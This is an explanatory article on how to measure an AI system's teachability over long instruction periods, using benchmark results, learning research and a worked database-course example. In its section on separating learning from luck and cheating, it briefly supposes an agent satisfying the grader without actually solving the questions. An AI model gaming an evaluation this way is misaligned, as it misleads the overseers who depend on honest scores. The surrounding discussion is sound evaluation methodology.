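# Measuring how teachable an AI system is over long instruction periods

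## What teachability is and why a single test score misses it

The teachability of an AI system is how much its performance improves per unit of instruction or practice, under stated conditions. Psychologists have measured learning in people since the 1880s, and education researchers have developed many methods from that work. Most testers of AI systems instead ask a fixed set of questions once and report the share of right answers. This was reasonable when large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text, which can then write, reason and code) did not change after release and kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Many products now keep notes, store information about their users or work on one job for days, so their abilities in the second month may differ from those at release.

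In an invented example, an insurer tests two AI systems, A and B, on sorting claims according to its own manual. On the first Monday, each sorts 40 of 100 test claims correctly. From that day through Friday, each also sorts 20 practice claims a day, and a supervisor corrects every mistake. The following Monday, each is tested on 100 new claims, and A sorts 43 correctly while B sorts 70. Both had the same 100 opportunities (an opportunity is one occasion to use a skill and get feedback on it), so A improved by 0.03 points per opportunity and B by 0.3. The insurer could not have predicted this difference from the first test, because both systems scored the same on it.

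### What the definition covers

"System" means the whole unit under test: the model, its tools, its memory and the software that runs it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) use the word the same way in *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of tests for improvement with experience, and their results show why this is useful. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several arrangements. The model achieved 25.4% of the improvement available to it when it could see the full history of its work, but only 18.2% when it had to maintain its own notepad. A teachability score for "Sonnet 4.6" alone would therefore have had no clear meaning.

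Teachability is separate from capability at a given moment. Suppose the insurer also tries a system C, which scores 75 on both Mondays. C is the best of the three at sorting claims, but its teachability on this job is zero. Asawa and colleagues warn of this case, in which a strong system scores high without learning anything while a weaker one scores lower but improves. The two Sonnet arrangements differed far more in their scores than in their gains. On a scale where an untaught GPT-5.4 is at zero and a perfect score is 100%, the notepad version reached 3.5% and the full-history version 22.3%.

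Giving an ordinary test twice would not fix the problem, because test writers deliberately choose unrelated questions, so answering one doesn't help with the next. Asawa and colleagues had to write tasks in which earlier questions help with later ones. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, where the tables have cryptic names and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. A system that works out the price convention early can answer later questions with far fewer queries. This improvement could not appear if each question went to a fresh copy of the system. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 120 professional tasks with five linked assignments each, makes the same criticism of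 general tests such as GAIA, whose tasks are independent and scored separately.

Teachability also differs from the speed of initial training, which is how fast a model's errors fall per word of training text or per unit of computing power. Initial training ends before the user starts working with the model. A model could learn very quickly by either measure and then retain nothing that a supervisor tells it.

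Teachability is also different from the ability to teach others. *TeachBench* (2026) measures teaching ability by the progress of a student model. On Chinese university-entrance mathematics, the best teacher model raised its student's accuracy by 7.63 percentage points, compared with 4.37 when the student only received a list of the relevant knowledge points. A test of teachability would instead hold the teacher fixed and vary the student. The two abilities need not go together. Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025) tested language models in both roles in *TutorGym*. The models were poor tutors, but when they were the students, their error rates fell much as human students' do.

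The words "under stated conditions" matter because the same lesson can help one system and hurt another. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) divide learning into learning from an instructor, learning from abstract concepts and learning from experience. When they gave models written descriptions of a game's rules and strategy before play, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, won less often than it did without them. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters mostly won more often.

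### Where a system keeps what it learns

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) divides what a system learns after release into three kinds, according to where it is stored. To illustrate all three with one lesson, suppose the supervisor tells the system on Tuesday that cracked windscreens belong under "glass", not "collision".

The lesson may exist only in the model's current input, called the context window. This is in-context learning. If a user corrects ChatGPT in the middle of a conversation, for example, the correction usually holds for the rest of that conversation but is gone when the user opens a new one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likens this to "long-term memory loss". The lesson can also vanish sooner, because the context window has limited space and the software around the model may drop the oldest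 material to make room.

In storage-based learning, the system writes the rule about windscreens into a note or file and rereads it later. ChatGPT's memory feature works this way, and so do the "skills" files that some coding agents read before they start a job. When a session ends, the system loses only what it didn't write down. But a note helps on Thursday only if the system finds it, reads it and applies it to the right claim, and each of those steps can fail even when the file is intact.

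Weight-based learning changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it as still mostly a research topic. The nearest everyday example is probably the code editor Cursor, whose maker retrains its coding model on data from live use, sometimes within hours. Cursor is a borderline case because Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by a developer. Its model also learns from all users pooled together, so no single customer can count on a particular correction surviving. Learning stored in the weights survives the end of a session, but later updates can overwrite it. Researchers have known about this problem in neural networks since 1989 and call it catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

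A product may combine all three, so a tester who wants to know what B learned in its week has to find out which were switched on. If B kept everything in one long conversation, its score may fall from 70 back to 40 when that conversation ends.

### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "learning" to mean relatively permanent changes that support later recall and use in new settings. "Performance" is what an observer can measure during or just after practice, including temporary fluctuations. Their review collects evidence that either can change without the other.

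Tolman and Honzik's 1930 experiment with rats is the classic case of learning that doesn't show in performance. Three groups went through a maze daily for 17 days. One group always found food at the end and one never did. The third found none until day 11, and until then it made as many errors as the group that never got food. Once the food appeared, its errors dropped almost at once to about the level of the group that had always been fed, which means the rats had been learning the maze during the ten days when their error counts showed no difference from the unfed group.

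A teacher who compares methods by scores during practice can pick the one that teaches less. In 1979, Shea and Morgan had people practise three sequences of arm movements, 18 trials each. One group finished all the trials of one sequence before starting the next, while another did the sequences in random order. The first group moved faster during practice, but the second did better overall on tests ten minutes and ten days later. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, found the same reversal with problems about the volumes of solids. Students who worked through one type at a time solved more during practice, but those who mixed the types did far better a week later.

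The warning about measurement applies to AI systems too, though the advantage of mixed practice may not, since they forget by other means. A system can do well on Friday afternoon because the morning's corrections are still in its context window, which is performance in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense. It can also do badly despite having learned a good deal. Language models tend to lose accuracy as their context fills up, much as tired trainees in the older motor-skill studies stopped improving but turned out, after a rest, to have kept learning. A system with a cluttered context might have written excellent notes that it could use only in a fresh session.

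For people, the standard remedy is a retention test. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles in physiotherapy* describes the usual form, in which the test comes some hours or days after the last practice trial so that temporary effects can fade. Waiting alone does little to a program, since its stored files don't change overnight. A closer equivalent is to test the program in a new session or after it has spent time learning something else.

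### Whether in-context learning counts as learning

Some researchers would object to calling B's progress learning if it took place only in the context window. Weitekamp and colleagues write that in-context learning is "arguably not a form of learning", because it leaves no permanent change in the model. They also suspect that the examples in their own prompts showed the models where and in what order to enter answers but taught them little new mathematics.

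*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proved that if a model's training data is a mixture of many hidden tasks, a few examples in the prompt can be enough for it to perform one of them well. The paper concluded that in this setting the model is identifying a task more than learning it. Results from later experiments are mixed. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tested models on abstract patterns that require no prior knowledge and found that they did more than memorize, but fell short of a general procedure that works with any symbols. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but found that models rely on regularities in the prompt and generalize poorly to unseen tasks.

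*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that running a model with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context but with slightly different weights. This makes it harder to distinguish a model that has changed from one that has only read something. But it doesn't answer Weitekamp and colleagues' point about permanence, because the equivalent change in the weights lasts only as long as the context does.

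What does answer them is a choice of unit. *Continual Learning Exam* writes one step of learning roughly as follows. Let θ stand for the model's weights, s for what the system keeps outside them, e for its latest experience, and U for whatever process turns experience into change. Then

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

and in a system with frozen weights θ′ = θ, so that all of the learning is in the step from s to s′. Weitekamp and colleagues are right about θ. A customer, however, deals with θ and s together, and if s survives until the next job then the system has changed in a way that matters to that customer. The working answer is therefore that a measurement of teachability concerns the whole system over a stated period. In-context learning counts in full if the period is one long session. If the period runs across several sessions, it counts only so far as something carries the lesson over.

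One drawback is that teachability is then no longer a fixed trait of a model, since a developer can change it overnight by switching a memory feature on or off. This approach also doesn't answer the objection about identifying tasks. If B already knew how to sort claims and needed only the firm's labels, its 30 points are real and useful to the insurer, but they are weak evidence that B could learn an entirely new trade. Tasks like the odd database help somewhat, because a model could not have learned from its training text how that database stores its prices. Even there, what the system learns may be closer to a handful of facts than to a new skill.

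### What education research offers, and what software allows

Education research has tools for most of these difficulties. A learning curve plots performance against opportunities to practise, which shows whether B was still improving on Friday or had levelled off on Wednesday. Knowledge tracing uses a pupil's record of right and wrong answers to estimate which skills the pupil has acquired, and tutoring programs use it to choose the next exercise. Tests of transfer and retention check whether the learning carries over to new problems and lasts after a delay. All of these methods had to allow for the fact that researchers can't undo a pupil's learning. They have to use other children to estimate how a child would have done without the lessons, and every extra test gives the child a little more practice.

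When the learner is software, the tester can often copy it, erase what it has learned and test it again. Asawa and colleagues use this to calculate their central measure, gain. They run a system through a sequence of tasks while it keeps everything it gathers (a stateful run), then give the same system the same tasks with everything earlier erased (a stateless run). The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score. Because the tasks are equally hard in both runs, the subtraction cancels out their difficulty.

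Suppose the second Monday's claims in the insurer's trial happened to be easier, and wiped copies of A and B both score 46 on them. B's gain is then 70 − 46 = 24 points, rather than the 30 given by the simple before-and-after comparison. A's gain is 43 − 46 = −3, so A, which had seemed to improve slightly, would have done better with its week of notes deleted. Dividing a gain by the room for improvement above the stateless score gives the normalized gain, which for B is 24 / 54, or about 0.44.

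Copying a system also allows tests that can't be done with human students. To track how a system's behaviour develops over time, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose pausing its learning at regular intervals and testing it then, so that it doesn't learn from the test. A tester could also save B on Wednesday night, then give one copy more practice and another a different supervisor. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so one wiped copy is not enough for comparison. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) averages five stateless runs and uses that mean as the common reference for every learning method it compares. All these tests require access to the system's state. If a product runs on its maker's servers, an outsider may have only a "clear memory" button and no way to check what it clears.

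## Choosing what to teach and how to teach it

Comparing a taught copy of a system with a wiped one is informative only if the course contained something to learn. The insurer's practice claims did, because the firm's manual had conventions that no outsider would know. Ready-made test questions rarely contain anything similar, so the tester usually has to build a course and decide how to teach it and who or what the teacher will be.

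### Material the system cannot already know

Asawa and colleagues accept a task into Continual Learning Bench only if it meets three criteria. *Headroom* means that any system starts well below the best possible score, because general training could not have supplied what the task teaches. *Shared latent structure* means that the problems have something in common that the system isn't told, such as a database's naming conventions or a poker opponent's habits. *Learning mechanism* means that early problems give feedback, such as error messages or failed tests, that helps with later ones.

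A model can often answer questions about text written after its training ended, so using such text gives less headroom than one might expect. For *INTERACT*, Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues (2025) collected 1,347 song lyrics, news articles, film plots, academic papers and images, all from after December 2023. They wrote a quiz on each and threw out questions that GPT-4o mini could answer without the source. The same model still got 47% of the remaining questions right without the source, and 72% of those on news articles. Kendapadi and colleagues think this is because new findings and events build on older facts. The model scored 80% after a written lesson, so the lesson added only about 33 points.

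*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to using truly new material. (It is separate from Asawa and colleagues' Continual Learning Bench, also shortened to CL-Bench, which tests learning from a run of experience rather than from a supplied document.) CL-bench has 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents or sets of documents. Experts invented the content, as with the legal system of a fictional country, altered real material such as historical events and mathematical definitions, or drew on very recent or obscure sources. With the documents removed, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable with INTERACT's 47%, because a CL-bench answer has to meet about 17 criteria on average and fails if it misses one, so partial knowledge would hardly affect the score.

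When altered material contradicts what a model learned in training, a low score may mean that the model couldn't set the old fact aside. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, asked models to multiply ordinary five-digit numbers using the rules of hexadecimal (base-16) arithmetic. After as many as ten attempts with feedback, no model got more than 20% right, though two versions of Claude 3.7 reached nearly 100% on normal multiplication. The scores were low partly because the model giving the feedback was also bad at hexadecimal. Invented material avoids most of the conflict with what a model has already learned.

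Questions in an ordinary benchmark are chosen to be unrelated, so chaining them together produces a task without shared structure. If a system's score stays flat over 40 such questions, the system may be a poor learner, or there may have been nothing to learn. Asawa and colleagues conclude that tasks have to be newly designed, but one of their six tasks shows that existing items can sometimes work. It uses 19 bug reports from SWE-bench, a well-known collection of real programming problems. They kept only two small projects and took from each a run of reports spanning at most a year, with no gap longer than 120 days. Bugs in one project often involve the same files and test commands, so a system that remembers these needs fewer steps to fix the next bug. They also scored the number of steps used, whereas SWE-bench scores only whether the fix works. It is less certain that this task leaves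 systems room to improve, because both projects are public and models may have been trained on their code.

*EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from the same lead authors as CL-bench, has a looser shared structure. Its 648 problems form 182 sequences of seven problems of the same type, such as sliding-tile puzzles of different sizes. Four annotators kept only the candidate questions on which they all thought a person could improve with practice. The puzzles share a method but no hidden facts, so a model that already knows the method has little to discover. Improvement on them would be evidence of growing skill at that kind of problem.

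### Checking that the course can be learned

For Continual Learning Bench, two authors reviewed each task, and then two or three experts in its field reviewed it independently. The experts judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early steps would help later, and whether a learner would improve measurably before the task ended. Each expert spent a little over two hours per review round.

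Expert approval of a task doesn't prove that the task can be learned. In one task, an agent estimates survival rates for 36 groups of patients with a fictional disease, using five studies that have different biases and different names for the same measurements. It receives no score along the way, so it can learn only by comparing the studies. The experts judged the hidden pattern learnable, but no system that Asawa and colleagues tested found it. The systems may be poor learners, or the pattern may be too faint for anyone to find in that data.

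A calculation can show whether knowing a task's hidden structure helps. For the poker task, Asawa and colleagues simulated an expert who knew each opponent's strategy but not the hidden cards. This expert won 9.49 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand, so knowing the strategies does help. A learner may still be unable to work them out from 120 hands of play, and the natural check would be to have a person or a simple purpose-built program try.

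Good material also takes a lot of expert time. Experts spent about 20 hours on each CL-bench document and its tasks, or roughly 10,000 hours on the whole set, and the material is no longer new to a model that has been trained on it. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) instead presents TraineeBench, which places a "trainee" agent in an unfamiliar simulated workplace and generates its tasks from rules. A tester can use such a generator to produce a new course for each trial, though someone still has to check that the rules produce something worth learning.

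### The form of instruction

Suppose a company's database stores prices from its Bristol warehouse in pence and all other prices in pounds. A teacher could state this rule (explanation) or show solved questions that depend on it (worked examples). The teacher could instead wait for a wrong answer and say what was wrong with it (corrective feedback), or give help only when the system requests it (hints on request). With unguided practice, the system has to detect without help that Bristol's sales look a hundred times too large.

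Explanation ought to be the easiest form of teaching to learn from, and CL-bench is a large test of how well models do so. The ten models in the original study, all from 2025, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These scores exaggerate the failure because a task counts as solved only if the model meets every criterion. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would solve only 0.92¹⁷ ≈ 24% of tasks with 17 criteria. Still, the models made real errors. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous cargo and demanded a safety override that didn't exist in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the override, but its safe alternative left out the request for airspace clearance that the manual required and never specified the drone or the destination.

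The models had the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 of the requirements in CL-bench and found 72% of them stated outright in the task or document. It also tested twelve methods for helping models use the material, and they improved little on putting the whole document in the prompt. Dou and colleagues report that the solving rate was about 6 percentage points lower when models had to work out the governing law from raw data in the document than when the document stated the rules. In unguided practice, the learner also has to work out the rules, and has to gather the data as well.

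EvaLearn compared worked examples with corrective feedback. In the examples condition, a model saw all the earlier problems in the sequence with correct answers. In the feedback condition, it saw the earlier problems with its own answers and a judge's detailed comments on them. In a third condition, it saw each problem alone. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, for five of the nine models.

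| Model | Each problem alone | Worked examples | Feedback on own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4 | 31.1 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5 | 36.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7 | 48.2 | 46.4 |

Seven of the nine models did better with feedback than with examples, and the average advantage over all nine was about 2.2 points. But four of the nine did worse with feedback than with no earlier problems. GPT-4o scored 4.4 points higher with feedback than with examples only because the examples had lowered its score, and it learned almost nothing from the feedback. A tester who hadn't also measured the model untaught would have wrongly reported that it learns well from feedback.

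*TeachBench* found that giving the teacher example problems could make a lesson less effective. The student in every test was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy rose by 7.1 points when GPT-5 taught it mathematics from a list of knowledge points, but by only 4.1 when GPT-5 also had example problems to teach with. Adding examples reduced the gain from 7.6 points to 3.3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher, and from 7.1 to 2.7 with Claude 4 Opus. This may be because, in the dialogues, teachers with examples spent their time correcting slips in those particular problems and explained less of the general method.

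The kind of feedback matters too. *Show or Tell?* taught symbolic tasks to models with 4 to 32 billion parameters through interactive task learning, in which the learner tries a task, asks questions and gets feedback. The models generalized better when the teacher only reminded them which rule they had broken than when it pointed out or corrected the error itself. With such reminders, interactive teaching often worked better than a fixed set of examples, especially for the stronger models. This fits TeachBench if learners carry over the rule, rather than the correction, to the next problem. EvaLearn's results are compatible with this explanation, since its problems were so alike that a comment on one could nearly serve as a rule for the next. The evidence is thin, though, and the only direct comparison of kinds of feedback used fairly small models.

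INTERACT tested help on request by having a student model ask five questions of a teacher model that had the source text. The student took the quiz after each answer. On the text sources, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 48% to 74%. A student that read a prepared lesson and asked nothing scored 79%, and asking five questions after the lesson raised that only to 81%. Kendapadi and colleagues also had models read dialogues in which another model had asked the questions, and concluded that this can't replace asking one's own. Their results don't support this very well. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better with a larger model's dialogues than with its own in three of four subjects, and the difference was under 3 points in all four. The information in the dialogue probably mattered more than who had asked for it. If so, testers could give every system the same transcript with little loss.

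### How well models take corrections

A teacher's corrections are useful only if the system acts on them. Jiang and colleagues measured this under nearly ideal conditions. A model answered a question, received feedback if it was wrong, and tried again, up to ten times. The feedback had three grades. In the weakest, the model was told only that its answer was wrong. In the middle grade, it saw the correct answer and wrote its own critique. In the strongest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critique. A filter masked the final answer wherever a critique revealed it.

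Better feedback helped a great deal. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest, Llama 4 Maverick ended with 22 correct answers with the strongest grade of feedback and 14 with the weakest. But every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the valid feedback, and on the contest problems even the best models stayed 15–25% short. Most of the remaining errors came from models failing to use clear and accurate feedback.

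On multiple-choice questions with four options and ten tries, a learner that crossed out each rejected answer would always finish with 100%. But the models often returned to the same one or two options after the feedback had ruled them out. On GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% when it was told only that it was wrong.

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, found similar shortfalls in GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same share of a set of hard mathematics problems at the first attempt, but GPT-5 gained more from feedback. Training can improve this ability. After the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations in which a teacher guided it through mathematics problems, it nearly matched the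 larger Gemini 2.5 Pro over several rounds of feedback. In a separate test on the small Gemma 3 12B, ordinary training and training with a teacher produced the same accuracy on first attempts, but the teacher-trained version's lead grew with every round of feedback. Developers can therefore make a model more teachable in ways that a test of first attempts alone wouldn't reveal.

Both experiments gave models repeated attempts at the same problem. Jiang and colleagues' score can't fall from one round to the next, because a question isn't asked again once the model gets it right. Repeated attempts are a good test of whether a model absorbs a correction. A measurement of teachability must also score the next problem, to test whether the system applies the lesson about Bristol's prices to a different question.

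### Fixing the teacher

A teachability score depends on the teacher as well as the learner. The student in TeachBench gained between 6.0 and 7.6 points in mathematics depending on which model taught it. GPT-5's lessons raised the same student's accuracy in history by 4.9 points and lowered it in chemistry by 5.7. A stronger teacher does not always produce better results. In INTERACT, replacing an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 70-billion-parameter one changed an 8-billion-parameter student's scores by no more than 1.5 points in any subject, probably because the teacher had little to do except pass on the contents of a document. Human supervisors are likely to differ more than these models did, since one may write a paragraph about every mistake while another only marks answers right or wrong.

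Anyone reporting a score should state who the teacher was, what it could see and when it stopped helping. The teacher doesn't have to be cleverer than the learner. Klissarov and colleagues used the same model in both roles and gave the teacher the answer key. The teacher could then give away the answer, so they searched its messages for the solution and had another model look for disguised leaks. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases. TeachBench avoided the problem by never showing the teacher the exam questions.

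Psychologists also have a way to standardize the amount of help. In the 1930s Lev Vygotsky argued that what a child can do with help shows more about the child's development than what the child can do alone. Later psychologists built tests that include teaching, an approach called dynamic assessment. In graduated prompting, a version that Ann Brown and Joseph Campione developed, the tester writes a series of hints from vague to explicit and gives them in that order, one at a time, until the child solves the problem. The score is the number of hints given, and lower is better.

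For the rule about Bristol's prices, the hints might be:

1. The answer is wrong.
2. The mistake is in the prices.
3. Bristol records its prices differently from the other warehouses.
4. Bristol's prices are in pence, so divide them by 100.

Suppose two systems each face four questions that depend on this rule. System X needs 4, 2, 0 and 0 hints, and system Y needs 4, 4, 3 and 3. Both eventually answer all four questions correctly, so they solve the same number, but X needs 6 hints in total and Y needs 14. The hints per question also show that X had learned the rule by the third question, while Y still had to be told most of it on the fourth.

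Some hints help more than others. Going from "wrong" to "the mistake is in the prices" may help far more than the next hint does, so Y's 14 hints don't necessarily amount to a little over twice the help X received. If the system is software, the tester can also copy it just before it answers and give each copy a different hint. This shows how explicit a hint has to be to work without earlier ones. Jiang and colleagues did a rough version of this by using only one of three grades of feedback throughout each run. Since language models can be sensitive to wording, a careful tester would also write each hint in several ways.

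### The fewest examples that could be enough

When the instruction consists of examples, learning theory provides a minimum to compare against. It is called the teaching dimension, and Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns worked out much of its theory in the 1990s. Let C be the set of all rules that the learner considers possible. The teaching dimension of a rule c is the size of the smallest set of labelled examples that fits c and no other rule in C:

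TD(c) = min |S|, where S is a set of labelled examples that fits only c

The teaching dimension of the whole set C is the largest value of TD(c) for any rule in it.

The standard illustration is a threshold on a line. Suppose the insurer requires a manager's signature for every claim of at least £t, where t is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. If t is 500, a teacher needs only two examples, a £499 claim that needs no signature and a £500 claim that does, because no other threshold fits both. A learner that chose which amounts to ask about could halve the range each time and would need up to 10 questions, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the claims arrived at random, with every amount equally likely, the learner would need 1,500 claims on average to see both £499 and £500. A score per example is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how the examples were chosen.

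Some rules take very many examples to teach. Suppose at most one of 1,000 suppliers is exempt from a fee. A single example can identify the exempt supplier, but showing that no supplier is exempt takes 1,000 examples, one for each supplier. A teacher could state either fact in one sentence, which is a good reason to explain exceptions rather than demonstrate them.

The definition assumes that teacher and learner agree on which rules are possible, but a language model may consider many others. The £499 and £500 examples also fit the rule that even amounts need a signature, or that round hundreds do. A third example, showing that £501 needs a signature, would exclude both. The teaching dimension is therefore a lower limit on the number of examples only for a stated list of rules. A system that needs six examples when two are enough may be a slow learner or may have started with a longer list.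 One that succeeds with fewer than the minimum has guessed well or already had some idea of the rule.

### A course about a company database

The following invented course combines these choices and is modeled on Continual Learning Bench's database task. A company sells garden tools from warehouses in Leeds, Hull and Bristol. An agent, made up of a language model and a file of notes that it keeps between questions, answers 40 questions about the company's orders. A typical question asks how much Bristol earned from spades in March. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. It starts with no description of the database, which follows four odd rules.

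| Skill | What the agent has to find out | Questions 1–20 that need it | After question 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table names | Orders from Leeds, Hull and Bristol are in tables q4, q7 and q9 | 20 | The tables become m1, m5 and m8 |
| Prices | Bristol's are in pence, the others in pounds | 12 | No change |
| Dates | Each date is a count of days from 1 January 2010 | 10 | No change |
| Cancelled orders | They stay in the tables with status 3, and totals must leave them out | 8 | No change |

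Many questions need more than one skill, and the second 20 questions use each skill as often as the first 20. The teacher is a fixed program that gives up to four graduated hints, like those about Bristol's prices, if the agent's first answer is wrong. The agent then moves on. Each question scores 1 if the first answer is right and 0 otherwise, so hints can raise the score only on later questions. The program separately records the number of queries and hints. For comparison, the tester runs wiped copies of the agent on the same 40 questions.

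The course meets the three admission criteria because the agent can't know the table codes in advance, the same four rules recur throughout, and both the query results and the hints contain information about those rules. The agent isn't told that tables are renamed after question 20, but a query that uses an old table name returns an error, so the agent can discover at once that this part of its notes is out of date. The change in Asawa and colleagues' original is harder to detect because one table keeps its old price column next to a new one with updated prices. An agent that relies on its notes therefore gets a plausible number and no warning.

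## Separating learning from prior knowledge, luck and cheating

Suppose the agent in the garden-tool course answers 10 of the first 20 questions correctly and 12 of the last 20. It may have learned from its queries and the hints, but the tester needs a control for each of the other possible explanations. The later questions may have been easier, or the agent may have known some of the material before the course began. If the tester allowed many attempts at each question and kept the best, the score would rise by chance. The agent might also have found a way to satisfy the grading program without working out the answers.

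### Comparison with a wiped copy

The stateless run controls for prior knowledge as well as difficulty, because a wiped copy's score on a question, b, depends on both. The stateful run adds the effect of experience, e, so its score is s = b + e. The gain on the question is then

g = s − b = e

and the average over all the questions is the gain for the course.

Suppose wiped copies of the agent get 4 of the first 20 questions right and 8 of the last 20, so the later questions were easier. The agent's own score rose from 10 to 12, but the benefit of its experience fell from 6 right answers to 4, perhaps because the renamed tables had made some of its notes useless.

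Over the whole course, the stateful score is 22/40 = 0.55 and the stateless score is 12/40 = 0.30. The maximum is 1.0, so

normalized gain = (0.55 − 0.30) / (1.0 − 0.30) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 36%

The wiped copy missed 28 questions, and experience made up for 10 of them. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement puts different tasks on one scale. Asawa and colleagues need this because they score poker in big blinds per hand and database questions by queries saved, then average the results.

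The measure comes from physics teaching. Richard Hake introduced it in a 1998 survey of mechanics test results from about 6,000 students, whose classes had started at different levels. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* gives the example of a class that rose from 44% to 63%, gaining 19 of a possible 56 points, which is a normalized gain of 0.34. Another class started at 32% and gained 47 points, a normalized gain of 0.69. Physics teachers conventionally call anything below 0.3 low and 0.3 to 0.7 medium, according to *A computational model for the evolution of learning physical micro-contents* (2024). The agent's 36% would count as medium, but those bands describe physics classes and mean little for a database agent.

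Hake subtracted students' scores before the course from their scores after it, so the effects of anything else that happened to them during the term also counted as gain. A stateless run, which tests a copy of the system with its memory wiped, is a stricter baseline because that copy differs from the taught one only in its experience.

### Where normalized gain misleads

Hake wanted a measure that didn't depend on where a class started, and normalized gain showed little correlation with starting scores across the survey's many classes. Individual studies often do find sizable correlations, as *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) notes. The formula itself can create a correlation when final scores are unrelated to starting scores, as they were in the course that *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) analysed. If AI systems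 all finished at 0.80 regardless of where they started, normalized gain would rank them only by how low they started, giving 71% to a system that started at 0.30 and 33% to one that started at 0.70.

Dividing by the room for improvement can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a second agent goes from 0.80 to 0.90 on the garden-tool course. It gains 4 questions where the first agent gained 10, but its normalized gain is 50% against 36%. It may be the better learner if the questions it had left were the hardest ones, but the formula doesn't account for difficulty. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) cites a study in which men learned more than women by normalized gain, while course grades, individual exams and other ways of calculating gain showed no difference.

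Normalized gain becomes unstable when the starting score is near the maximum. A system that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 has a normalized gain of −0.10/0.05 = −200%, and the formula divides by zero for a system that starts at 1.0. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) ran the same tasks from law, finance and other fields separately and then in sequence. In the office tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex got every exact-match item right separately but only half of them in sequence. Normalized gain is undefined for that drop, and the drop isn't visible in the overall office score, which rose slightly from 0.731 to 0.738.

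Hake's definition avoids most of this by averaging a whole class's scores before calculating the gain. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) explains that a class average is almost never close to perfect. Many researchers instead average each student's gain, and *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) warns that the two methods can differ quite a bit for small classes. Suppose a system goes from 0.30 to 0.55 on one task and from 0.95 to 0.85 on another. The average of its two normalized gains is −82%. Averaging the scores first gives (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 20%. Asawa and colleagues average the questions within each task but then average the normalized gains of their six tasks, so one task near its maximum could dominate the result, although their headroom requirement makes that unlikely.

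A system can show a large gain because it started very badly. In the task about survival rates for a fictional disease, a system scores zero if its estimates are only as good as giving every group of patients the study's overall rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all twelve systems on this task, from about −1.58 to −0.78, but its final score was the lowest and still worse than that simple guess. For this reason, Asawa and colleagues report gain together with the final score and the cost.

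### Results on Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues ran each system through the six tasks five times, except OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which they ran once. The table compares different kinds of memory with the same model. Besides the full history and the notepad, it includes the memory systems Mem0 and ACE and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones at each step. ACE updates a "playbook" after every question, and Claude Code compresses its conversation when it gets long.

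| Model | Memory | Normalized gain (%) | Cost of one run of all six tasks ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
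| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

The best system achieved only a quarter of the improvement available to it, using the simplest kind of memory, the full history. Dedicated memory mostly did worse than the full history, although Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4 and a notepad did slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

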